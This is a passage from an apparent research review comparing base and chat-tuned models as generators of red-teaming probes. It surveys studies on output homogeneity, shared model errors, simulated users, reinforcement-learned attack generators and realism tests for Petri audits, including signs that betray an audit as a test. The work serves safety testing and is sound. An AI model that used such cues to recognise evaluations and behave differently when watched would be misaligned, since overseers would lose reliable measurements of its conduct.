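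Some models' answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so the motto is weaker evidence about pooling models from different developers.

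Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request, took the 50 most similar and counted the models that had written them. On average, there were about eight. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. They warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when the models have similar training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these figures lack a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. To estimate this effect, the researchers had a language model label the main idea of each answer in a sample of the original data. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them scored above 0.8. Grouping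 the answers by embeddings instead gave 0.72 and 32%. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what we would expect if their ideas always differed. However, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. A random draw of 50 answers from the pool would include about 22 models, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody has worked out what 25 truly different generators would score.

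The clearest evidence of shared content comes from a test that does not use embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what models compared time to when asked for a metaphor about it. The comparison was to a river in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a tester who pooled those 15 models would still mostly get rivers. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so human answers might converge too.

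Most of the rarer comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors. The 617 answers that gave one metaphor used only 11 different comparisons. Another 26 appeared only in the multi-metaphor answers, most of which came from five of the 15 models. For this request, asking one model for a list might well produce more ideas than asking 15 models for one answer each.

### Models compared with people

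*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) adds the missing comparison with human answers. The study gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven chat-tuned models, each from a different developer. Two were the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task, described earlier. In the third, Forward Flow, test-takers start from a word such as "candle" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind.

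The table shows the mean cosine distance between the answers of two respondents. A higher value means more variety.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so someone who looked at one model at a time would not notice how similar the models were to each other. Wenger and Kenett repeated the alternative uses analysis with only one-word answers, to remove differences in phrasing. The distances were then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The gap halved, so shared phrasing may explain some of the original difference, but the models were still clearly more alike than people were.

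Wenger and Kenett then compared the unrelated models with five models from the Llama family. The average distance was 0.445 for the unrelated models and 0.441 for the Llama models, so using models from different developers added almost no variety. The test had very little power to detect a small difference, and Wenger and Kenett think the full distributions show slightly less variety within the family. Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. A system message that demanded bold, original answers and promised $200 for the best score raised the distance between the unrelated models from 0.459 to 0.576.

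### Similar content in different words

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 279 requests from Infinity-Chat. They removed irrelevant and incomplete answers, then compared the rest on 25 measures of content and form. The table gives four of these measures as distances, so a higher value means less similar answers.

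| Measure | Two answers from one model | Answers from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 |
| Wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 |
| Type of opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 |

To compare the measures, Qiu and colleagues calculate

N = (R − B) / (R − W)

where W is the distance within a model, B is the distance between models and R is the distance between random answers from the whole collection. N is 1 if answers from two models are as close as answers from one. For embeddings, R is 0.895 and N is 0.905, the highest of all 25 measures, which makes the models look almost interchangeable. But nearly all the random pairs answer different requests, the same kind of comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Without it, the embedding distance between models is 74% greater than the distance within one. Sentence-by-sentence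 matching gives a difference of only 22%.

These distances allow a rough estimate of what pooling adds. In a large sample split evenly between two typical models, half the pairs are from the same model and half are from different models, so the mean distance is halfway between W and B. It would be about 0.139 by embeddings, a 37% increase over one model, and 0.292 by sentence matching, an 11% increase. The smaller increase is probably the better guide to content, because people's ratings of how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning correlated more strongly with sentence matching (0.61) than with embeddings (0.42). Neither figure measures how many new hypotheses the second model would contribute.

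The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to examine three years of releases and found a significant fall in diversity. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026, with one release a year from each. The distance between families fell by 10.0% when measured by embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

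If this continues, a mixed set of generators could become more useful, because each generator would repeat itself more while differing more from the others. However, some of the largest increases in difference between families were in vocabulary and in how answers begin and end, and a tester gains little from two versions of the same probe that differ only in these ways.

Mixing instruction-tuned checkpoints of two models might produce more diverse prompts than mixing the finished assistants. Qiu and colleagues compared checkpoints from the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 recipes and found that the average embedding distance between models fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Sentence matching and wording showed the same convergence. However, the study covered only two recipes, and its base models can't be compared directly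 with the later stages because they needed example answers in their prompts.

### Shared mistakes

Models that make the same mistakes might also overlook the same tests. Measuring shared mistakes requires an adjustment for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency:

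k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. "Expected" is the share for two independent models with the same accuracies. If each model is 90% accurate, independent models would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the real models match on 91%, k is 0.5.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues correct this with CAPA, a measure that counts agreement only when both models choose the same option and uses the probability each model gives to every option. If two models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, independent models would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If the two models actually agree with probability 0.75, their CAPA score is about 0.28. Goel and colleagues found that scores rose with capability,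 so stronger models made more similar mistakes even after adjusting for the agreement expected from independent models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for accuracy differently, by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Agreement was again substantially higher for accurate models, and also for models that shared a developer or base architecture. Mixing developers should therefore reduce the overlap somewhat, but less so when all the models are strong. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that accurate models may choose them more often, which could explain part of the pattern.

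This is only indirect evidence about generators, because a multiple-choice exam supplies the options, while a generator has to produce its own. Two models could give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question and still produce quite different scenarios for testing honesty.

In the work on shared mistakes, Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers as right or wrong. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. A judge that filters probes from a mixed set of generators might also favour the generator most like itself, which would remove some of the variety that pooling was meant to add. None of these studies tested this.

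### Omissions in generated software tests

Omissions are easier to count in software, because a program's code shows which inputs a thorough test should try. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B write tests for 895 complex Java functions using four prompting strategies, which gave 14,320 tests. The strategies ranged from a direct request to methods that analysed the function's possible paths or told the model which planted faults its tests had missed.

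About a fifth of the models' tests failed to run, and the rest mostly tested what happens when everything goes well. They covered more than 93% of the relevant true-or-false values but only 38.8% of empty inputs, 34.8% of null inputs (where a value is missing) and 23.8% of negative inputs. Shi and colleagues also altered parts of each function to see whether the tests would detect the changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.100 for error-handling code and 0.312 for fallback branches.

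These averages combine all the models, so they can't show whether the models skip the same inputs. Whether they do makes a large difference to the value of pooling. If four models each covered 34.8% of null inputs independently, together they would cover about 82%, but if they all skipped the same ones, they would still cover only 34.8%.

Shi and colleagues point out that human testers share the models' bias towards normal inputs. If the models learned it from human-written tests in their pretraining data, I would expect their base models to have it too, so adding a base model to the pool might not help.

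Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured overlap directly, though in programs instead of tests. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program and take the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 competition-style problems in five programming languages with three prompting strategies. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, independent failures would overlap on an average of

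F₁F₂ / T

tests. Two programs that each fail 4 tests out of 20 should therefore share 0.8 failures on average. Sharing three would be about three standard deviations above that.

Failures overlapped less among programs from different models than among programs from the same model, but still far more than independence would predict. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With programs from a single model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

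A search for unexpected behaviour should benefit more from partial independence than a vote does, because a vote among three programs fails if two are wrong, while a search with three generators misses a kind of probe only if all three miss it. The 44% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much coverage pooling would add. The finding about underlying faults still applies to search, because probes that look different can test the same hypothesis.

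Behavioural testing also has no equivalent of the function's source code, which shows the branches and inputs to check. The political-bias scenarios that Gupta and colleagues collected with Bloom come closest, because they sorted the questions from four developers' models by type. Pooling those models would balance opinion and policy questions, but it would not fix the shortage of cultural questions because all four had it.

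### Pooling on a fixed budget

Comparing a pool of models with one of its members can be misleading if the pool has more answers. In the metaphor experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of embeddings varies in. It averaged 17.4 for a single model and 43.7 for all 15 together, but the single model had 50 answers and the pool had 750. Some of the increase would probably have appeared even if one model had written all 750.

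Liu and colleagues compared the 18 open models described earlier, keeping the total at 50 answers. The table gives the same score as before, based on the total quality of the distinct answers, for the *NOVELTYBENCH* team's own requests and for those from WildChat.

| Source of the 50 answers | Written by the team | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 47.0% | 23.8% |
| Best two models, 25 answers each | 45.6% | 25.6% |
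| Random model for each request | 37.5% | 18.1% |
| Best model for each request | 59.6% | 33.0% |

Splitting the budget between the two best models lowered the score slightly on one set, where the models came from two developers, Alibaba and Meta. It raised the score slightly on the other set, but both models there came from the OLMo 2 family, so the gain is not evidence for mixing developers.

Even that gain disappeared on held-out WildChat requests, which Liu and colleagues had not used to choose the models. Both methods scored 23.8%. The pair produced fewer distinct answers than the single model (39.1 compared with 42.6), but their average quality was higher (3.4 compared with 3.0 out of 10). Shorter lists may explain some of the higher quality, because each model in a pair writes only 25 answers, and Liu and colleagues found that answers get worse as a list goes on. Two separate lists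 of 25 from the same model would have been a useful control.

Choosing the right model for each request helped much more than splitting the budget. No model was best for every request, and more than five were each clearly best on at least 5% of the WildChat requests. The 33.0% in the table required collecting and scoring answers from all 18 models to find the best one, so it is not a fair equal-budget result. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best model from the request instead. On the held-out requests, using the classifier's top choice alone reached 26.3%, and splitting the budget between its top two choices reached 26.7%.

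A tester looking for unknown behaviours can't easily copy this method, because the classifier learned from hundreds of requests with scored answers, and the tester has no such scores.

A search found no equal-budget tests of pools that include a base model, and none that pooled generators of behavioural probes and counted distinct hypotheses. The nearest published work, *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), merges a chat-tuned model with its own base model to trade quality for diversity without further training. This produces a single generator, so it can't show whether two separate generators would cover more.

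A fair test of pooling would compare sets with the same number of probes, such as 200 from one chat-tuned model, 100 each from two developers' models, and 100 each from a chat-tuned model and a base model. It would also need a set made of two separate batches of 100 from the same model, because starting a new batch could add variety by itself. The researchers would then count the distinct hypotheses among the usable probes in each set.

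## Trials in which generated probes were run against a target model

A search found no trial that ran probes from a base model and from a chat-tuned model against the same target and counted the distinct behaviours each set exposed. Several trials come close, but most measured how often the target failed, how realistic the probes looked or how varied their wording was. A few sorted failures by type, but did so to compare search methods, simulated users or test suites.

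### Half a million questions for Gopher

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a base model to look for questions that would make a chatbot say something offensive. Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, was both the generator and the target. To generate a question, the team prompted Gopher with the line "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by "1.", and kept the output up to the first question mark. To get a reply, they used a hand-written prompt that led Gopher to continue the conversation as a chatbot. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on labelled conversations, classified the replies as offensive or not.

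The team collected 500,000 different questions this way, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. About 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% in a set that paid human testers had written for an earlier study. Perez and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models concentrate on different failures, so a tester should use both.

They then tried to raise the failure rate. One method put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, strongly favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply the classifier scored at 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. This method drew more offensive replies, with little change in the variety of the questions' wording. Training Gopher further on the successful questions drew offensive replies about as often, but the new questions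 were less varied.

Reinforcement learning had the largest effect. It rewarded the generator when the target's reply was offensive and applied a KL penalty. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With the strongest of the three penalties, the questions were about as varied and as successful as the human testers' questions. The penalty had a weight of α and the rest of the objective a weight of 1 − α, so α / (1 − α) has roughly the role of β in the optimum derived earlier. This ratio was about 0.43 with the weakest penalty and 0.67 with the strongest.

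The generator settled on one question because it was rewarded for every failure, whether or not the failure was new. Suppose there are ten kinds of question. One kind makes the target fail half the time, and the other nine do so 5% of the time. A generator that asks 200 questions of the first kind gets about 100 failures, all of one kind. A generator that asks 20 questions of each kind gets only about 19 failures, but on average they cover 6.8 of the ten kinds. Comparing failure rates would favor the first generator, even though the second explores better.

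Perez and colleagues measured failure rate and variety of wording (by Self-BLEU), but not the number of distinct behaviours. They sorted the successful questions into clusters to understand why the chatbot failed, but they fixed the number of clusters at 100 in advance, so it isn't a count of distinct behaviours. They built every generator from Gopher, a base model, so their results don't show how a chat-tuned generator would have done. The target was also a base model, and a modern assistant may fail in different ways.

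The trial shows that a base model with a one-line prompt can write usable probes in bulk. The team wanted hundreds of thousands of questions because they expected Gopher to favour some topics and groups of people over others. If a kind of question has a probability of one in 100,000, a run of 500,000 has a 99% chance of including it, compared with 1% for a run of 1,000. Runs that large are possible because the questions are short. A tester who runs long audits can run far fewer, so the generator's preferences matter more.

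### Probe writers that settle on one pattern

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model to write the user's side of a conversation. One task was to make a target model withdraw a correct answer. The Qwen3 model succeeded in under 3% of tests before this training and in 18% to 58% after it, depending on the target and on how many turns the Qwen3 model wrote.

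The trained writers tended to settle on the single pattern that worked most often. We would expect this from the optimum derived earlier, because the team left out the KL penalty. A writer trained on past conversations by supervised learning, with no reward for success, typically produced more varied probes, but it succeeded less often.

When Huang and colleagues trained several prompt writers on one example each, the writers learned different patterns. Some of these patterns rarely worked across the full set of tests, but a tester could still want them in a mixed set of generators, because a pattern that fails on most tests may be the only one that exposes a particular weakness. All the writers started from the same model, so different training examples were enough to produce different patterns. In the earlier comparisons of answers, by contrast, using models from different developers often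 added little variety.

Requiring the writer to state a strategy before writing its message also raised its success rate against one target from about 40% to almost 80%. The team think this helped the writer explore, though they measured success and not how many strategies it tried. Adding example strategies made no further difference.

The main results are success rates and numbers of queries to the target. The remarks about variety come from reading the probes and listing patterns, so they don't show how many distinct failures a set of separately trained writers would find on a fixed budget.

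### Simulated users from base models

Another weakness of chat-tuned models as generators is that they tend to slip back into the role of assistant. Huang and colleagues mostly limited their writers to two turns for this reason. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Flipping the Dialogue*. A simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its role in only 39% of cases and otherwise tried to answer the question.

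Naous and colleagues trained a simulated user, UserLM-8b, from the Llama 3 8B base model. They took 343,951 real conversations from WildChat, wrote a general description of what each user wanted, and trained the model to produce the user's messages. UserLM-8b kept to its role in 94% of cases. Its opening messages also repeated fewer words than GPT-4o's, scoring 94.6% for word variety, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and 94.0% for real users.

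The team then ran the simulated users against a single target model, GPT-4o. In each conversation, the simulated user had to get GPT-4o's help with one of 65 maths or programming tasks, and the team ran each task ten times.

| Simulated user | Difference in wording between conversations | Range of turns | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 3.7 to 5.7 | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 4.0 to 5.4 | 74.6% |
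| UserLM-8b | 0.71 | 2.1 to 6.7 | 57.4% |

The target model did much worse with UserLM-8b, which is derived from a base model, than with the chat-tuned generators. UserLM-8b also varied more in wording and pace. This trial is the closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of generator on the same target, but it measured variety of wording and failure rate, and nobody sorted the failures by type.

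The simulated user may also have caused some of the extra failures. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added its own requirements. About a fifth of these concerned names, such as a request to call a function "rabbit". If the scoring program required the original name, a target that used the new one would fail the test.

UserLM-8b is also no longer a base model, and its advantage may come more from its training on real users' text than from starting as a base model. To separate the two effects, Naous and colleagues gave Llama Instruct models the same training. The models that started from a base model predicted real users' messages better. Of those that started from Instruct models, the 8B version did worse than the 1B version. These results measure how well the models fit real users' text, not how many failures they would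 expose.

Starting from a base model does not guarantee variety, as results in *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) show. The study used 483 conversations in which real people tried to complete airline and retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. One of its scores measures how well a set of simulated users covers the range of behaviour among the real ones. On this measure, UserLM scored 0.62 and GPT-5.4 mini, a chat-tuned model with no persona, scored 0.64. USP, another user model trained from Llama 3 8B Base, scored 0.00.

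Two chat-tuned models reached the highest score, 0.83, with personas that Kantharuban and Mueller had derived from real conversations. Their program compares real users' messages with what ordinary simulators would have said at the same point, and turns the differences into written instructions. The instructions can therefore correct habits of chat-tuned models, such as excessive cooperation, as well as describe a particular person.

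The same study judges failures better than a success rate can, by labelling whether the agent, the user or the environment caused each one and comparing the types of error the agent made with simulated and real users. The simulated users that sounded most human did not always reproduce the failures the agent had with real users. Simulated users with the study's derived personas came closer to those failures than users built with other persona methods, and caused fewer failures themselves. But the study did not compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, and it aimed to match the failures that real users meet, which would exclude rare ones that a tester might want to find.

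### Matched pairs writing user messages

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of models, consisting of seven base models and their post-trained versions. Given the start of a conversation, each model generated eight versions of the user's next message. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chatbot logs and two sets of task-oriented dialogues between people.

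On the Reddit conversations, the base model's messages were more varied than those of its chat-tuned counterpart in every pair, measured by both wording and embeddings. On Reddit and the chatbot logs, the base models' messages had nearly the same distribution as human messages, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes go off topic, and such messages would count as variety.

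If a simulated user volunteers all its preferences in the first message, the test can't show whether the target model would have asked about them. In one example, the simulated user was planning a day out and had a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human participant and the base model both replied that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, and it immediately asked for outdoor seating. Across the model families, users simulated by instruction-tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with about 1 for the base models and for people.

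The team also tried a *tandem model*, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a chat-tuned model picks the one that best fits the conversation. The chat-tuned model cannot change the text, whereas the refiner in BARE rewrites each draft. The chosen messages were almost as varied as the base model's own. Their sequences of conversational moves, such as requesting something and then giving a detail, also matched human sequences better than those of any single model. Base models did not always score higher than chat-tuned ones on this last measure, since Qwen2.5 14B did slightly better after instruction tuning.

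No target answered these messages, so the study measured only variety and realism. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared Qwen3.5 4B with its base version as simulated users in conversations with an assistant about a writing task. The base model behaved slightly more like real users, with a divergence of 0.557 against 0.609 for Qwen3.5 4B. The researchers call this result preliminary, and they did not count the assistant's failures.

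### Realistic prompts in Petri audits

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports the trial most directly relevant to automated audits. The researchers first got base models to write more realistic user prompts than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, even when Haiku had many real examples in its context. They then gave one of the base models to a Petri auditor as a tool.

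The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could send the tool a short description of a prompt and the number of versions to write. Llama 3.1 405B Base wrote the versions at temperature 1, and the auditor chose one to send to the target, Claude Sonnet 4. The team ran ten audits of up to 30 turns for each of five sycophancy scenarios. For comparison, they also ran ordinary Petri, Petri with a realism filter, and Petri with a file of real user prompts for inspiration.

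A judge model tested realism by comparing an audit with a real conversation and deciding which was real. The real conversations came from 25 WildChat users in strange or vulnerable situations, so that the subject matter alone would not reveal which conversations were audits. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. The tool raised the share of audits that fooled the judge from 23% to 47% for the first user message alone, but brought no improvement for whole transcripts.

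To find the cause, the team had a second model check how often the judge's reasoning mentioned each of three signs of a test. With the tool, mentions of unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%. The judge still often mentioned conversations that followed too neat a story and scenarios that seemed designed to test harmful content.

As a check, the team examined cases where the judge mistook a real conversation for a test. In these, it again often cited harmful content, but rarely the neat story or the user's behaviour. Harmful content therefore makes this judge more likely to call a conversation a test, whether it is real or invented, while the neat story is more specific to the audits. This diagnosis is plausible but unproven, because a judge's stated reasons may differ from what decided its choice. The team suggest working on the structure of the conversation next.

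This trial measured realism, not variety, so ten copies of one convincing message would have scored well. The base model also had little chance to widen the search, because a person had written the five scenarios and the chat-tuned auditor wrote every description and picked from the drafts. The base model could change how a user phrased a request for praise, for example, but not the topic of the audit. The disappointing result for whole transcripts therefore provides little evidence about whether base models are a good source of new hypotheses. Testing that would require a base model to write the scenarios.

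### Counting distinct failures fairly

A trial comparing generators by distinct failures would need a rule for counting them, and raw counts can mislead. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that target models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. Weaker models may fail in more diverse ways, as the paper concludes, but a larger sample of failures will usually fall into more clusters even when the underlying diversity is the same. If failures are spread evenly over 20 kinds, ten failures will cover about 8 kinds on average and forty will cover about 17.

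Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, remove this effect as follows.

1. They pool the failures that all the methods found on the same target.
2. They turn each failure into an embedding of the probe and the target's response, and cluster the embeddings once for the whole pool. The number of clusters is the one that separates the groups best.
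3. They find the method with the fewest failures and draw a random sample of that size from every method's failures.
4. They calculate the share of all clusters that each sample reaches, repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

They also calculate how evenly each sample is spread across the clusters, because a method could reach many clusters while most of its failures are in one.

The study compared ways of searching for requests that make the target model fail. A program picks a combination of features, such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors, and a language model writes a user request with those features. An evolutionary algorithm can then recombine the features of requests that made the target fail. A diversified version also rewards requests that are far from the failures already found, and replaces some unsuccessful requests with new combinations. One variant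 picks the new combination that is furthest from the earlier failures.

The table shows the results of two-hour searches for unsafe answers from GPT-4o, averaged over six runs.

| Search method | Failures found | Clusters reached in equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search for failures only | 216 | 58% |
| Diversified, random replacements | 96 | 74% |
| Diversified, most distant replacements | 114 | 69% |
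| Random combinations of features | 77 | 76% |

The search that aimed only for failures found nearly three times as many as random combinations did, but those failures were much more alike. Gopher's questions about invisibility showed the same pattern. Across all five systems, the average share of clusters was 72% for the failure-only search, 77% and 78% for the two diversified versions, and 78% for random combinations. The diversified searches generally found more failures than random combinations did, with about the same breadth.

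The language models that wrote the requests ran at temperatures of 0 or 0.2, so nearly all the variety came from the features. As with the evolved personas described earlier, a narrow generator could produce varied probes, but they varied only in ways that somebody had listed. The list included spelling errors, so this search would have included the kind of prompt that exposed the planted behaviour in Google DeepMind's trial.

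Comparing equal-sized samples of failures shows how varied each generator's failures are, but a tester usually also wants to know how many kinds each generator found in total. Suppose that, on the same budget, generator A produces 200 failures, 191 of one kind and one each of nine others, while generator B produces 20 failures spread evenly over five kinds. A random sample of 20 failures from A would include only about 1.9 kinds on average, compared with five for B, even though A found ten kinds in total. A comparison of base and chat-tuned generators should therefore report both the number of kinds in equal-sized samples and the total number found on an equal budget.

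The clusters are only as reliable as the judge and the embeddings. The judge in the safety tests scored 0.79 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, so the pool probably contains some harmless answers. Two requests on different topics can also fall into separate clusters even when the target failed on both for the same reason.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that use tools such as email and banking, and they treat a failure as new only if the fixes for known failures don't prevent it. They avoid embeddings because they consider similarity in meaning an unreliable sign that two failures have the same cause. They first have a model write a short rule for each failure in an existing test suite, specific enough to stop that failure. They keep a small set of rules that together cover the suite, then add these to the agent's instructions one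 at a time. After each addition, they rerun the remaining cases and discard any that are now safe, so the cases left at the end are failures the old suite missed.

Chen and colleagues looked for new failures by having a model write 25 abstract patterns of unsafe tool use and then 20 concrete cases for each. More than 20% of the unsafe behaviours they found persisted despite the rules. Asking a model directly for 500 test cases worked less well. This fits the earlier suggestion that a generator should list its ideas before developing them. However, all the methods compared relied on prompting, and the comparison did not test a base model against its chat-tuned version.

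A hundred surviving cases could all be versions of one new failure, so the share of surviving cases does not measure how many kinds of failure a generator found. To count kinds, a researcher could write a rule for every failure that a base model and a chat-tuned model exposed, and then, for each generator, find the smallest set of rules that stops its failures. The generator whose failures needed more rules would have found more distinct problems. The count would depend on whether the target obeyed the rules and on how broad they were, since "always ask the user first" might stop a dozen unrelated failures.
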